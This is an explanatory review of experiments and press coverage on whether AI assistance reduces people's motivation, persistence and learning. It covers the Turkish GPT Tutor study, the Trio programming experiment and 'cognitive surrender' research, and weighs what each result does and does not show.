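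Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 Americans who regularly used AI to think of one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Participants rated how much various motives had mattered for each, on a scale from 1 to 7. The six intrinsic motives, which included "To grow and learn new things" and "To express my true self", averaged 4.93 for work made alone and 4.08 for work made with AI. In a preregistered replication with 250 people in Britain, the averages were 4.81 and 4.21.

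These gaps are larger than the half-point drop in the example above, but they don't show that AI reduced anyone's motivation, because participants chose when to use it. Someone who wrote a poem for a sister's wedding without AI, but asked ChatGPT for a poster for the office party, may have cared less about the poster from the start. The subtitle's claim that AI use "reduces" psychological benefits is stronger than a comparison of remembered projects can support.

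The American results contain a hint of this problem. Motives such as earning money or gaining fame were also slightly weaker for AI-assisted work (3.16 against 3.47), as we would expect if people had used AI for projects that mattered less to them in every way. But the British repeat didn't find this difference, and projects done with and without AI were broadly similar in type and in whether anyone had paid for them. AI may well change how creative work feels, but Carson and colleagues would need to assign its use at random to be sure.

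### What "metacognitive laziness" means

The phrase "metacognitive laziness" often appears in discussions of AI and motivation. It became known through an experiment with 117 university students that found no difference in motivation.

The students wrote an essay and then revised it. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from ChatGPT, a human expert, a checklist tool that analysed their writing, or nobody. The ChatGPT group's essay scores improved most, rising by about 2.0 points more than the scores of students with no help, 2.1 points more than those of the expert group, and 2.2 points more than those of the checklist group. All three differences were statistically significant.

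The better essays didn't reflect more learning. The groups did about equally well on a test of what they had learned about the topic (P = 0.44) and on a test of whether they could apply it elsewhere (P = 0.996). The researchers had set up ChatGPT not to write the essay for students, but they noticed that some students pasted in sentences from it that suited the marking scheme. They see the lack of extra learning as a warning, but the tests didn't show harm either, since students who used ChatGPT knew about as much afterwards as students who had worked alone.

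After the task, the four groups' ratings of intrinsic motivation did not differ significantly. The students who worked without help reported the least interest and enjoyment and the most pressure, while those with the checklist reported the most interest. But each group had only about 29 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if d is at least roughly 0.74, which is conventionally between a medium and a large effect. The experiment could easily have missed a drop like the one Wu and colleagues found. Motivation was also measured after students had received help, not after they had lost it.

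Metacognition is thinking about your own thinking, such as planning an essay, checking whether it answers the question and judging whether a paragraph works. The researchers use "metacognitive laziness" to mean depending on AI for this supervision and doing less of it yourself, so "laziness" doesn't refer to how students felt.

The researchers inferred it from records of what students did during the task. They classified the activity into types such as reading, planning, revising and evaluating, then looked at how often each type occurred and what tended to follow it. Students without help often went from revising back to the reading material or the instructions. Students with ChatGPT tended to alternate between revising and consulting the chatbot. Those with a human expert moved more between checking the instructions and evaluating their work.

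"Laziness" is a harsh name for this pattern. The researchers classified conversations with ChatGPT separately from other activities, so a student who asked the chatbot whether the second paragraph answered the question might have been evaluating the essay without being counted as doing so. In one respect, the ChatGPT group looked more diligent than the students with an expert or no help, because they more often planned before they read. The researchers acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness and recommend developing one.

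Later writing has sometimes left out these details. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026), a review article, cites the same experiment as evidence that handing these activities to AI can "stunt intrinsic motivation". The experiment measured motivation and didn't find this effect, though the review's theoretical argument is reasonable. People tend to be more motivated when they feel in control, and delegating the planning may reduce that feeling.

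In *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, Carrigan (2026) likes the concept but doubts that experiments like this can measure motivation. Carrigan argues that most of what "motivation" means is missing when it is reduced to how students engage with separate tasks designed by a research team, and calls for studies that follow people over time. This is a good objection to claims about how AI affects students' love of learning. It is a weaker objection to narrower claims that a short experiment can test, such as that people find a particular task duller just after losing ChatGPT.

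### What ratings and skips each capture

People's ratings of their effort don't always match their behaviour. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, participants reported less effort when they used AI but didn't finish any faster. Both results can be true, because someone can work less hard for the same four minutes. Effort ratings alone might have led a researcher to assume that AI saved time, and timing alone would have suggested that it made no difference. The tasks all took less than five minutes, so AI may still save time on longer ones.

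Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed identical advertising slogans to nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, telling some that a human had written them and others that AI had. The researchers asked how meaningful the task felt and measured effort by whether people offered a slogan of their own. As Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* explains, the AI label had only a small effect on how meaningful people said the task was, but it noticeably reduced their effort. Participants didn't use AI themselves, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of losing a chatbot.

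One clear advantage of a questionnaire over a skip button is that everyone's answer is informative. In Liu and colleagues' reading experiment, most people who lost the chatbot skipped nothing, and the skip rate would be the same whether or not some of them were much more bored than people in the control condition. A rating from 1 to 7 could pick up a change in motivation among people who carried on. It would also have helped explain why others skipped, since someone who was interested in a fraction problem but had forgotten the method could say so.

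The disadvantage of ratings is that they are easy to influence. A person who has just used ChatGPT, lost access to it and then seen a question about boredom can guess what the researcher expects and may answer accordingly. Small differences in wording also matter. Contractor and Reyes asked about enjoyment, Lee and colleagues about satisfaction with the result, and Carson and colleagues about reasons for making something. Reports tend to call all of these motivation, but a person could enjoy writing a story, dislike the result and have written it only for the money.

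Pressing "skip" is harder to dismiss as politeness or guesswork than a self-report, because the person actually stops working on the problem. But people who are bored don't always stop. Wu and colleagues' participants reported less interest in the second task, yet according to Dataconomy they did it about as well as people who had never used AI, or only slightly worse in some cases. Liu and colleagues could test whether interest and skipping are connected by asking participants to rate their interest just before each test problem, with the skip button still available. If losing the chatbot lowered those ratings and the people with the lowest ratings did most of the skipping, that would be much stronger evidence that skips reflect motivation. If people skipped problems they had just rated as interesting, difficulty would be the more likely reason.

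## What people can do after AI help: school mathematics, physics, programming and logic puzzles

After AI help, people can find a later task duller and also do worse at it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had asked a chatbot for answers scored lower on the test and those who had asked for hints did not, but participants had chosen which kind of help to ask for. Other researchers have assigned the kind of help at random, taught people something new, or compared the AI with a teacher. Their results range from a clear loss to a large gain.

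### Hints and answers, assigned at random

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school. Some classes had a chatbot that would give answers, some had one that was supposed to give only hints, and some had no AI.

Nearly a thousand students in the 9th, 10th and 11th grades took part in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions during the semester. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so they had more reason to try than Liu and colleagues' participants, who were paid the same however well they did.

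Students in the control classes practised with their textbook and notes. The other students also had a laptop with a GPT-4 chatbot. One version, GPT Base, had instructions to help with the problem and do what the student asked. The other, GPT Tutor, had instructions to ask what the student had tried, reveal as little as possible at first and never give the full solution. In one practice problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who typed "What is the answer?" would usually get an equation from GPT Base, while GPT Tutor would ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

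*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani and colleagues, gives the control classes' average marks and the other classes' differences from those averages, adjusted for factors such as students' previous grades. This table adds the differences to the control averages.

| Average mark (out of 1) | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.284 | 0.421 | 0.645 |
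| Exam | 0.321 | 0.267 | 0.317 |

Students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the control classes during practice and 17 percent lower in the exam. The exam loss of 0.054 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.10. Dividing the loss by the standard deviation of marks gives a d of about −0.2, almost the same as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

Students with GPT Tutor did no worse in the exam than students without AI. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.02, so any harm from this tutor was probably small. This is much stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues had from the 82 people who chose to ask for hints. The result is also a little disappointing, because the GPT Tutor students got more than twice the control classes' marks in practice but learned no more than those classes, which had worked through the same problems with a textbook and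 got most of them wrong.

Exclusions are less of a concern here than in Liu and colleagues' first experiment. The main analysis leaves out honours classes, which the school hadn't filled at random, and students who hadn't completed a start-of-semester survey. Absences were similar across the three groups.

### Did copying do the harm?

The two chatbots differed both in how readily they gave answers and in the information they were given. GPT Tutor had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had to solve the problems itself using GPT-4, which in 2023 was far worse at mathematics than today's models. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Perhaps GPT Base did harm because it taught students wrong methods.

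Bastani and colleagues tested whether the chatbot's mistakes had misled students by comparing paired practice and exam problems. If they had, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice counterparts the chatbot often got wrong. Its logical errors greatly lowered practice marks but had no clear effect on the matching exam marks. Students also seemed no better at catching its arithmetic errors, which they should have been able to spot, than its logical ones. The researchers concluded that most students were just copying its answers.

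That is probably right, though their own estimates leave some doubt. They imply that an error-free GPT Base would have lowered exam marks by 0.035, about two-thirds of the actual loss. The interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.02, so the harm from copying alone is not statistically significant in this analysis. But Liu and colleagues gave their chatbot the correct solutions, and people still did worse after losing it, so wrong answers can't be the whole explanation.

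The chat records also suggest copying. Students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, spent 13 percent more time with it and increasingly offered their own attempts as the sessions went on.

Neither group judged its own learning well. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the control classes, and students with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. A student who copies answers and then feels ready for the exam has no obvious reason to study differently for the next one.

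### Help that people choose to take

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, also studied what happens when AI takes over part of the reasoning. Participants solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five rules. The researchers recruited 150 Americans with university degrees through Prolific and analysed data from 124 of them.

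Everyone first solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, 42 people continued alone, while the other 82 could click a button marked "Get AI help". The AI was simulated, and each click revealed the correct position of one of the puzzle's six objects, chosen at random. Then everyone solved another set alone. The session took about an hour.

A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents during the middle phase. The researchers randomly assigned 43 people to pay 0.1 points per click (about 1.5 cents) and 39 to pay 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents), expecting those who paid less to click more. On average they did click twice as often (6.67 times against 3.33), but individuals varied so much that even this difference was not statistically significant.

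The result that looks most like Liu and colleagues' comes from the final phase, when people who had used the button placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, about 11 percent fewer than the 3.86 placed by people who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask for help, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers in the second fraction experiment. Of the 75 non-users, 42 had no button and 33 had one but didn't use it. If those 33 were already better at the puzzles than the people who used the button, including them would make the non-users look better even if using it did no harm.

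The groups that the researchers assigned at random allow a fairer comparison. Between the opening and final phases, everyone got faster on average:

| Group | Improvement, in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|
| No help available | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 1.32 |

The order is what we would expect if easy help hinders learning, but the evidence is weak. Participants with cheap help improved by 0.63 less than those with no help, and the published test result implies a 95% interval from about 1.6 less to 0.3 more. Wu, Belem and colleagues report P < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give P of about 0.2.

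They also excluded eight people whose account of their AI use didn't match the computer's record, a rule that could hardly have applied to people without AI. With only about 40 people in each group, even eight exclusions could affect the results.

In the final phase, people who had had cheap help were as accurate as everyone else, but took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people who had worked alone throughout (P = 0.01). This suggests that they didn't give up sooner. The researchers paid 18 cents for every puzzle solved in this phase, and people might have been less patient without the money.

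Wu, Belem and colleagues suspected that the number of clicks mattered less than what people did before clicking. For each puzzle, they measured what share of the time a person had spent working alone before asking for any help, and called it the "solo share". They then used a statistical model to estimate how each person's underlying ability had changed:

expected change = 0.668 − 0.531 × starting ability + 0.125 × solo share

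Starting ability and solo share are measured from their averages, so 0.668 is the improvement of an average participant. The minus sign means that people with lower starting ability improved more. The last term means that people who worked alone for longer improved more than others with the same starting ability. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, the coefficient for requests was 0.0004, which is close to zero.

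If this is right, two people could click equally often and learn different amounts, because one clicked immediately and the other only after getting stuck. The idea is sensible and fits how students used GPT Base. However, the interval for 0.125 barely excludes zero (0.002 to 0.246). Nobody was randomly assigned to think for longer, so the result could also arise because more determined people both wait before clicking and learn faster. A better test would lock the button for the first minute of each puzzle for a random half of participants.

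### Programmers learning something new

Adults doing fractions are mostly brushing up a skill they learned at school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who had to learn something from scratch. They did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude.

The researchers recruited 52 programmers and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. All 52 used the programming language Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could see a participant's code and write the full solution to either task on request. Both groups had instructions,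 examples and web search.

Straight afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points, covered finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or 15 percent of the available marks (d = 0.74, P = 0.010). Anthropic reports averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group, and describes the AI group as scoring "17% lower", although a chart on the same page shows about 65 percent for the group without AI. These gaps are in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower than the other group's.

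The effect is larger than any that Liu and colleagues found, but it is less certain because each group had only 26 people. A rough 95% interval runs from 4 percentage points, which would be a minor loss, to 27, which could be the difference between passing and failing a course.

People with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. They ran into a median of one error, compared with three in the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by solving those errors, since the quiz gap was widest on questions about bugs.

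They watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| What people did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got it to write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
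| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their bugs, over and over | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged 33 percent. These results don't establish that asking for explanations protects people completely, though many readers concluded that it does.

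But the gap between the two halves is suspiciously large. Judging by the spread of scores implied by the published effect size, it is about as wide as the gap that would result from ignoring behaviour and splitting the AI group into higher and lower scorers on the quiz. Either these habits determine almost everything about how much a programmer learns in half an hour, or the patterns partly reflect hindsight and luck. Each pattern included only two to seven people, so luck must have played some part. Good programmers may also be more likely to ask about concepts. Anthropic says this part of the study "does not draw a causal link".

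### Was the comparison fair?

The blogger jenniferplusplus argues in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* that the comparison fails because only one group had decent tools. Professional programmers normally work with software that completes their code and corrects their typing. The experiment took place on a job-interview website that seems to have had neither feature, and only the AI group had a substitute. In a pilot, people without AI kept running out of time over details of Python unrelated to Trio. The researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as they could, which the blogger thinks was especially stressful for people without AI.

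These complaints are fair if the experiment is meant to measure speed, but they do less damage to its result about learning. After the pilot, Shen and Tamkin added hints on the Python details that had caused trouble. Four of the 26 people without AI still failed to finish the second task, so that group may well have been at a disadvantage. But losing time to typing errors would have left them less time to learn Trio, and stress rarely improves quiz scores. Bad tools should therefore have lowered their scores, yet they did better than the group with AI.

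The critic has a stronger point about errors. If people learn by running into errors, those who spent 31 minutes having the AI fix their bugs should have learned a lot, but they got the lowest scores. Although there were only four of them, their scores suggest that programmers learn from an error mainly when they have to work out what caused it.

The critic also objects that a quiz taken minutes after the task doesn't show what anyone will remember next month. Anthropic concedes this.

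In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke calls it obvious that people learn less from a task when AI writes their code. Goedecke is more interested in whether they learn less overall, since someone who learns 75 percent as much from each task but does twice as many tasks learns more in total.

The arithmetic is right, but on this experiment's figures the extra speed doesn't make up for the loss in learning. The AI group's quiz score was about 75 percent of the other group's, so to break even, people with AI would have to do a third more tasks in the same time (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). They finished in about 23 minutes rather than 25, which allows only about 9 percent more. Even the four people who had the AI write everything would have managed only about 28 percent more tasks, and they scored just 39 percent on the quiz. Quiz scores are a crude measure of learning,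 though, since some people could have answered a few questions before they started.

Goedecke points out that half the AI group slowed themselves down by at least sometimes retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it. Retyping didn't help them in the quiz. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. Newer coding agents do far more of the work unprompted, so people using them would work faster but probably learn less. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with agents, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding.

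Both groups in Shen and Tamkin's study said they had enjoyed the tasks, but in written comments some people who had used AI said that they had been "lazy" or that they wished they had focused more on the library, Trio. Their behavior was reasonable, because they had a flat fee of $150, a deadline and an assistant that could finish the job, and they had little reason to share the researchers' goal that they learn Trio.

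### A tutor in place of a class

The best-known positive result comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard, where the students' own goal was to learn. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and three colleagues built an AI tutor for the course and tested it in autumn 2023 with fewer than 200 undergraduates. Students using the tutor worked through a lesson in their own rooms, while the comparison group attended the usual class in person.

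Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the AI group averaged 4.4 on a test after the lesson and the class averaged 3.6. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. Both can be true if students started at about 2.8, because the gains would then be 1.6 and 0.8, even though the AI group's final score was only about a fifth higher. In a conference abstract, Miller and Kestin describe the learning gains as "approaching a standard deviation", which would be a much larger effect than most in education.

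The comparison was also demanding because the class used active learning, in which students work on problems together with an instructor's help. Active learning usually teaches more than a lecture does. In the University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics*, a longtime promoter of active learning describes being "a little alarmed" by the result but glad that the researchers hadn't settled for beating a lecture. The writer agrees with another commentator that such a tutor is best used to introduce material before class, leaving class time for working on it together.

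Students also reported feeling significantly more engaged and motivated with the tutor than in class. Like the Middlebury students' enjoyment ratings, these responses describe work done with AI. Nobody has reported how motivated the physics students felt about their next problem set.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the AI group also worked at home and at their own pace. A well-made set of notes and exercises might have produced some of the same gain. Harvard students taking physics are also unusually likely to use a tutor as its makers intended.

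### What separates the gains from the losses

The difference between the physics result and the others makes more sense when we consider what the AI replaced. In Turkey, students could use GPT Base in place of their own practice, and most did. At Harvard, the tutor replaced a class. A student who has a chatbot find the equation of a line misses practice in what the exam will test, while one who learns about a topic from a tutor instead of a teacher still does all the same work.

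The comparison group matters just as much. Practising alone is about the best preparation for a test that people take alone, so a control group that practises is hard to beat. Control groups practised this way in the fraction experiments, in Turkey and in the puzzle study. A control group that is stuck is much easier to beat. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people. Those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got no help. People also benefited from help written by human tutors, which was not significantly worse than ChatGPT's.

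AI help seems to have larger effects, good or bad, when the task is new. A good explanation helps newcomers more because nothing they already know will get them started, but they also lose more by skipping the work. Someone who copies twelve fraction answers still has whatever they remember from school, while a programmer who pastes in a Trio solution may learn nothing about Trio. The physics students, who had the largest gain in these experiments, and the programmers, who had the largest loss, were both learning something unfamiliar.

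This suggests that AI could do much of the work around learning without harm, as long as the learner still does the part being tested. For example, it could choose the exercises. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* describes a randomised trial of a tutor that tailored problems to each student and modestly raised final test scores. This brief secondhand report deserves less weight than the Turkish experiment, but it does describe a gain on a later test, which GPT Tutor's hints didn't produce.

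### Longer than an hour

The Turkish students, the programmers and the puzzle solvers all took their final tests within about an hour of using AI. The theory of desirable difficulties suggests that later tests would show bigger differences.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) includes one of the few repeated tests. The researchers asked students to recall a line of the code they had produced. Immediately after the task, 22 of the 26 students who had worked without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used ChatGPT. By a later quiz, the number who couldn't recall any line had risen from 7 to 12 in the ChatGPT group and stayed at 1 in the group without AI.

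This is a narrow measure. People remember a sentence they wrote better than one they pasted, and a programmer can understand code without being able to recite it. The students without AI also spent longer on the work, an average of 24 minutes compared with 16, so they had more time to remember it. Still, the gap widened, as the theory predicts.

The only evidence on effects over years is observational. A June 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, compared results on mathematics placement tests before and after the release of ChatGPT. On supervised tests, the share of word problems students got right fell from about 80 percent to about 60 percent. It rose on unsupervised tests, presumably because some students were using the chatbot. Scores on graphing problems, which are harder to paste into a chat window, did not fall.

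The graphing problems make this more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a general decline in mathematics, such as one caused by pandemic school closures, should have lowered scores on both graphing and word problems. It still isn't an experiment, and something else may have affected word-problem scores in those years, such as a change in how schools teach word problems or in students' reading. If ChatGPT is the cause, these students never properly learned the skill, unlike the experienced doctors in other studies, who may have lost some of a skill they already had.

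## Does AI make people lazier? The press reports and the evidence from work

Laziness is a lasting tendency to avoid effort in general, even when making an effort would be good for you. One observation isn't enough to detect it, since someone who takes the lift because they have a heavy suitcase may well take the stairs tomorrow. Liu and colleagues observed each participant for about a quarter of an hour, so they couldn't tell whether someone who skipped a fraction problem had become lazier.

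### The first reports

Six days after the preprint appeared, Psychology Today published a column, which QOSHE carried as *AI and the 10-Minute Mind* (2026), with the line "Ten minutes of AI use erodes the persistence that 10,000 hours demands." Ten thousand hours is a popular estimate of how much practice it takes to become an expert. The experiments don't show whether someone who skips a fraction problem would also give up a long-term pursuit such as learning the violin.

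Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* said that ten minutes with AI had made people dependent on it, and that losing it led to worse performance and "burnout". Liu and colleagues didn't measure burnout, which is exhaustion from prolonged stress, usually at work, and three fraction problems are very unlikely to cause it. The idea may have come from other research the article mentions on "AI brain fry", a kind of fatigue among people who use AI heavily at work.

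Engadget also wrongly described the participants as people who use AI for demanding work such as writing and coding. They were Americans on a paid research platform, doing fractions or reading short texts. Engadget did warn that the study had not yet been peer reviewed, and mentioned that people who had asked for hints did better than those who had asked for answers.

Some of the strong language came from the researchers. Engadget quotes Rachit Dubey telling the news site Futurism that people are "not willing to try without AI". That describes only a minority of the people who lost the chatbot in the experiments. They still tried 80 percent of the test problems in the first experiment, 90 percent in the second and 92 percent in the third.

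Cramer's May article had a headline about impaired "brain performance", which makes a lower score on three problems sound like a medical finding. The experiments included no brain scans or other brain measurements.

The Jerusalem Post, relaying a report in The Independent, correctly reported that people who had used AI for ten minutes did worse and gave up more often once they lost it. But it then wrote that the short-term gains from AI could cause serious cognitive harm if they accumulated over time. This wording suggests that harm comes only after long use, whereas Liu and colleagues found harm within minutes and also worried that such harm might build up over years.

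### How the wording changed

Liu and colleagues themselves wrote that AI assistance "comes at a heavy cognitive cost" in the version of their summary that Engadget quoted. In the version for the October conference, they wrote that "it can come at a cognitive cost".

The new wording fits the results better. The effect on solve rates in the second experiment was small by the usual convention, so "heavy" was hard to defend. "Can" is more accurate because some people who used the chatbot showed no detectable loss. But anyone who read about the study in the spring saw the stronger sentence, and few of them will have compared the versions.

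Engadget quoted the researchers as writing that "sustained AI use erodes the motivation and persistence that drive long-term learning". In the conference version, that sentence begins with "If". Without that word, the quotation turns a possibility that the experiments didn't test into a finding.

In the conference version, Liu and colleagues also ask readers not to treat the results as "broad evidence that AI lowers persistence and independent ability for all tasks", but the title still has no "can" or "may". They also still claim to provide evidence for "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that people will slowly lose influence over society as AI takes over more of what they do. A 15-minute experiment can offer very little evidence about that. At most, it identifies one way the process might begin.

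The paper compares the danger to the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water because it doesn't notice the change. Several news outlets repeated the comparison, but it doesn't match the experiments. They found a sudden drop in persistence right after the researchers removed the chatbot, and they couldn't have detected a slow decline.

### The October coverage

The University of California, Berkeley, where Brian Christian is a researcher, issued a press release on 9 October. In *The Good Thing About Hard Things*, Newport (2026) quotes the release's summary that relying on AI too much "erodes our cognitive fitness", as well as Christian's comment, "You almost couldn't ask for a clearer story."

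The results are fairly clear for solve rates, which were lower in the AI condition every time, but not for persistence, because the largest experiment found no significant difference in skipping. "Cognitive fitness" is also a much broader idea than anything the researchers measured. Physical fitness changes over weeks of training or neglect, and worse performance just after using AI doesn't show a comparable loss of cognitive fitness.

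Five days later, China's *Science and Technology Daily* said in a headline that ten minutes of AI reduces people's ability to concentrate (Zhang Mengran, 2026). The Epoch Times referred to attention span. The experiments measured neither. Researchers could test attention by asking people to watch a screen for rare signals, or by recording how often they look away from a problem. Someone who stares at a fraction problem for three minutes and then skips it has concentrated well, but the experiments still count this as giving up.

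Zhang also wrote that, as in the first experiment, people in the second who had lost the chatbot gave wrong answers or gave up, while the others continued to the end. The skip rates in the second experiment were 10 percent for people who had lost the chatbot and 7 percent for the others.

The article connects the study to older research on tools and memory. In a 2011 experiment by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, people who expected to be able to look information up later remembered it less well, but remembered where to find it. This is a good example of saving effort without being lazy. People put less work into memorising facts they expected to have available, and the result gives no reason to think they would work less hard at anything else.

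Live Science published a report on 26 October with a headline that said AI assistance erodes motivation. But the summary beneath it accurately said that people who had used AI to get answers were more likely to give up and fail once they no longer had it. A day later, Live Science's *Is AI making you lazier?* inaccurately told readers that people who rely on AI for basic tasks "became less motivated over time".

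That sentence suggests that researchers followed regular AI users while their motivation declined. Liu and colleagues instead gave a chatbot to people chosen at random and tested them once, a few minutes later. Their design is better for showing cause and effect but can't show what happens over time.

Live Science then asked its readers whether they agreed with the findings. According to Live Science's *'It isn't under control at all'*, more than 140 people voted, and 30 percent of them said they didn't use AI at all. That leaves roughly 100 votes from people who could report on their own experience. Even in a random sample of 100 AI users, any percentage could easily be off by 10 points either way. These voters weren't a random sample, since they had chosen to vote after seeing an article about AI and laziness. One commenter wrote that AI "makes people lazy" and gave the example of an acquaintance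 who asks it one question and gets a detailed answer, but someone using a good encyclopedia could be described the same way.

A bigger and better poll would still not have settled the question, because people can report feeling lazier but can't observe how motivated they would be now if they had never used a chatbot.

### Three views from the workplace

For *Is AI giving employees a distaste for effort?*, published on 8 October in the trade publication Human Resources Director, Dunham (2026) interviewed three people who study work. Each gave a different answer.

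Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology and management at Babson College, said yes. He thinks that people start using AI to be more productive but become "less interested in exercising their brains", and that this is already leading to mistakes. He gave the example of recruitment, where a company writes a job advertisement with AI, an applicant uses AI to tailor a CV and cover letter to it, and the company uses AI to read the application and write the rejection.

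The example shows a bad process, but it is weak evidence that people dislike effort. If an employer lets software screen 500 cover letters, an applicant who spends an evening writing one is probably wasting their time. The same applicant might work hard on a letter if they knew a person would read it.

Steven Shaw, of King's College London, questioned the word "distaste" because it suggests a deliberate choice. He thinks reward is the more likely explanation. Someone accepts an AI's answer, the work gets done faster or turns out well, and they do it again until it becomes a habit. Distaste for effort might follow later.

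The blog post about Skinner's rats used the same theory to explain why people gave up after losing a chatbot, but the theory didn't easily explain why they stopped doing arithmetic. Shaw avoids this problem by using the theory only to explain why people keep asking the chatbot.

Someone who asks a chatbot to draft emails at work out of habit may still enjoy a difficult crossword at home, because a habit depends on its setting. A distaste for effort should show up at home too. Liu and colleagues' results provide a little evidence that using AI can still affect people after they stop, but only on the same kind of problem a few minutes later.

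Shaw also pointed to pressure from employers. If a company tells everyone to use AI, an employee who relies more on their own judgment may look slower than a colleague who accepts whatever the AI produces. Shaw called this "a bit of an arms race". Even people who like thinking hard then have a reason to do less of it.

Gabriella Kellerman, of Boston Consulting Group, said that they had seen no evidence of an overall distaste for effort. They had seen over-reliance on AI for specific tasks, which can weaken people's skills but can be prevented by employers. Kellerman's research on "AI brain fry" suggests that some people are working beyond their natural capacity because they use or supervise so many AI tools. The firm advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the problem being preventable, but tired employees are still hard to reconcile with a general decline in effort.

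Liu and colleagues are less hopeful about prevention. The Decoder reported that they regard chatbots that ask guiding questions, and limits on use, as "band-aids", because the temptation to hand over work remains as long as instant answers are easy to get. In the Turkish school experiment, students whose chatbot tutor gave hints avoided the exam loss that the ordinary chatbot caused, which supports Kellerman's view. But those students couldn't switch to the ordinary chatbot during the lesson, whereas an employee who finds the company's tutor annoying can open another chatbot.

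Dunham also cites a 2026 IBM study in which 60 percent of employees worried about losing skills, most often critical thinking. This figure shows that the concern is widespread, but it doesn't measure anyone's thinking. People who worry about losing a skill may also take more care to keep it.

### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw's view draws on experiments conducted with Gideon Nave of the Wharton School and described in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

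They gave 1,372 people problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, and anyone who checks can catch the mistake with simple arithmetic, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

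Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set up to give correct answers to some problems and wrong answers to others. These participants consulted it on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, they were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the assistant was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it misled them.

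These results show that many people didn't check answers they could have checked. Whether that was lazy depends on how often the assistant is right. Let q be the share of problems on which it is right. If people go on relying on it to the same extent, having it changes their accuracy by

25 × q − 15 × (1 − q)

percentage points. This is zero when q is 15 ÷ 40, or 0.375. An assistant that is right more than about 38 percent of the time would therefore improve people's results on average, even if they went on checking it as little as they did in the experiment. With an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, they would gain 22.5 points and lose 1.5, for a net gain of 21.

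So accepting the answers could be sensible for someone who expects a good assistant. It is a bad policy when a single mistake could do serious harm, as in medicine or law, or when the person is supposed to be learning. The experiment's main weakness as evidence about everyday life is that the researchers planted far more errors on easy problems than a current chatbot would make.

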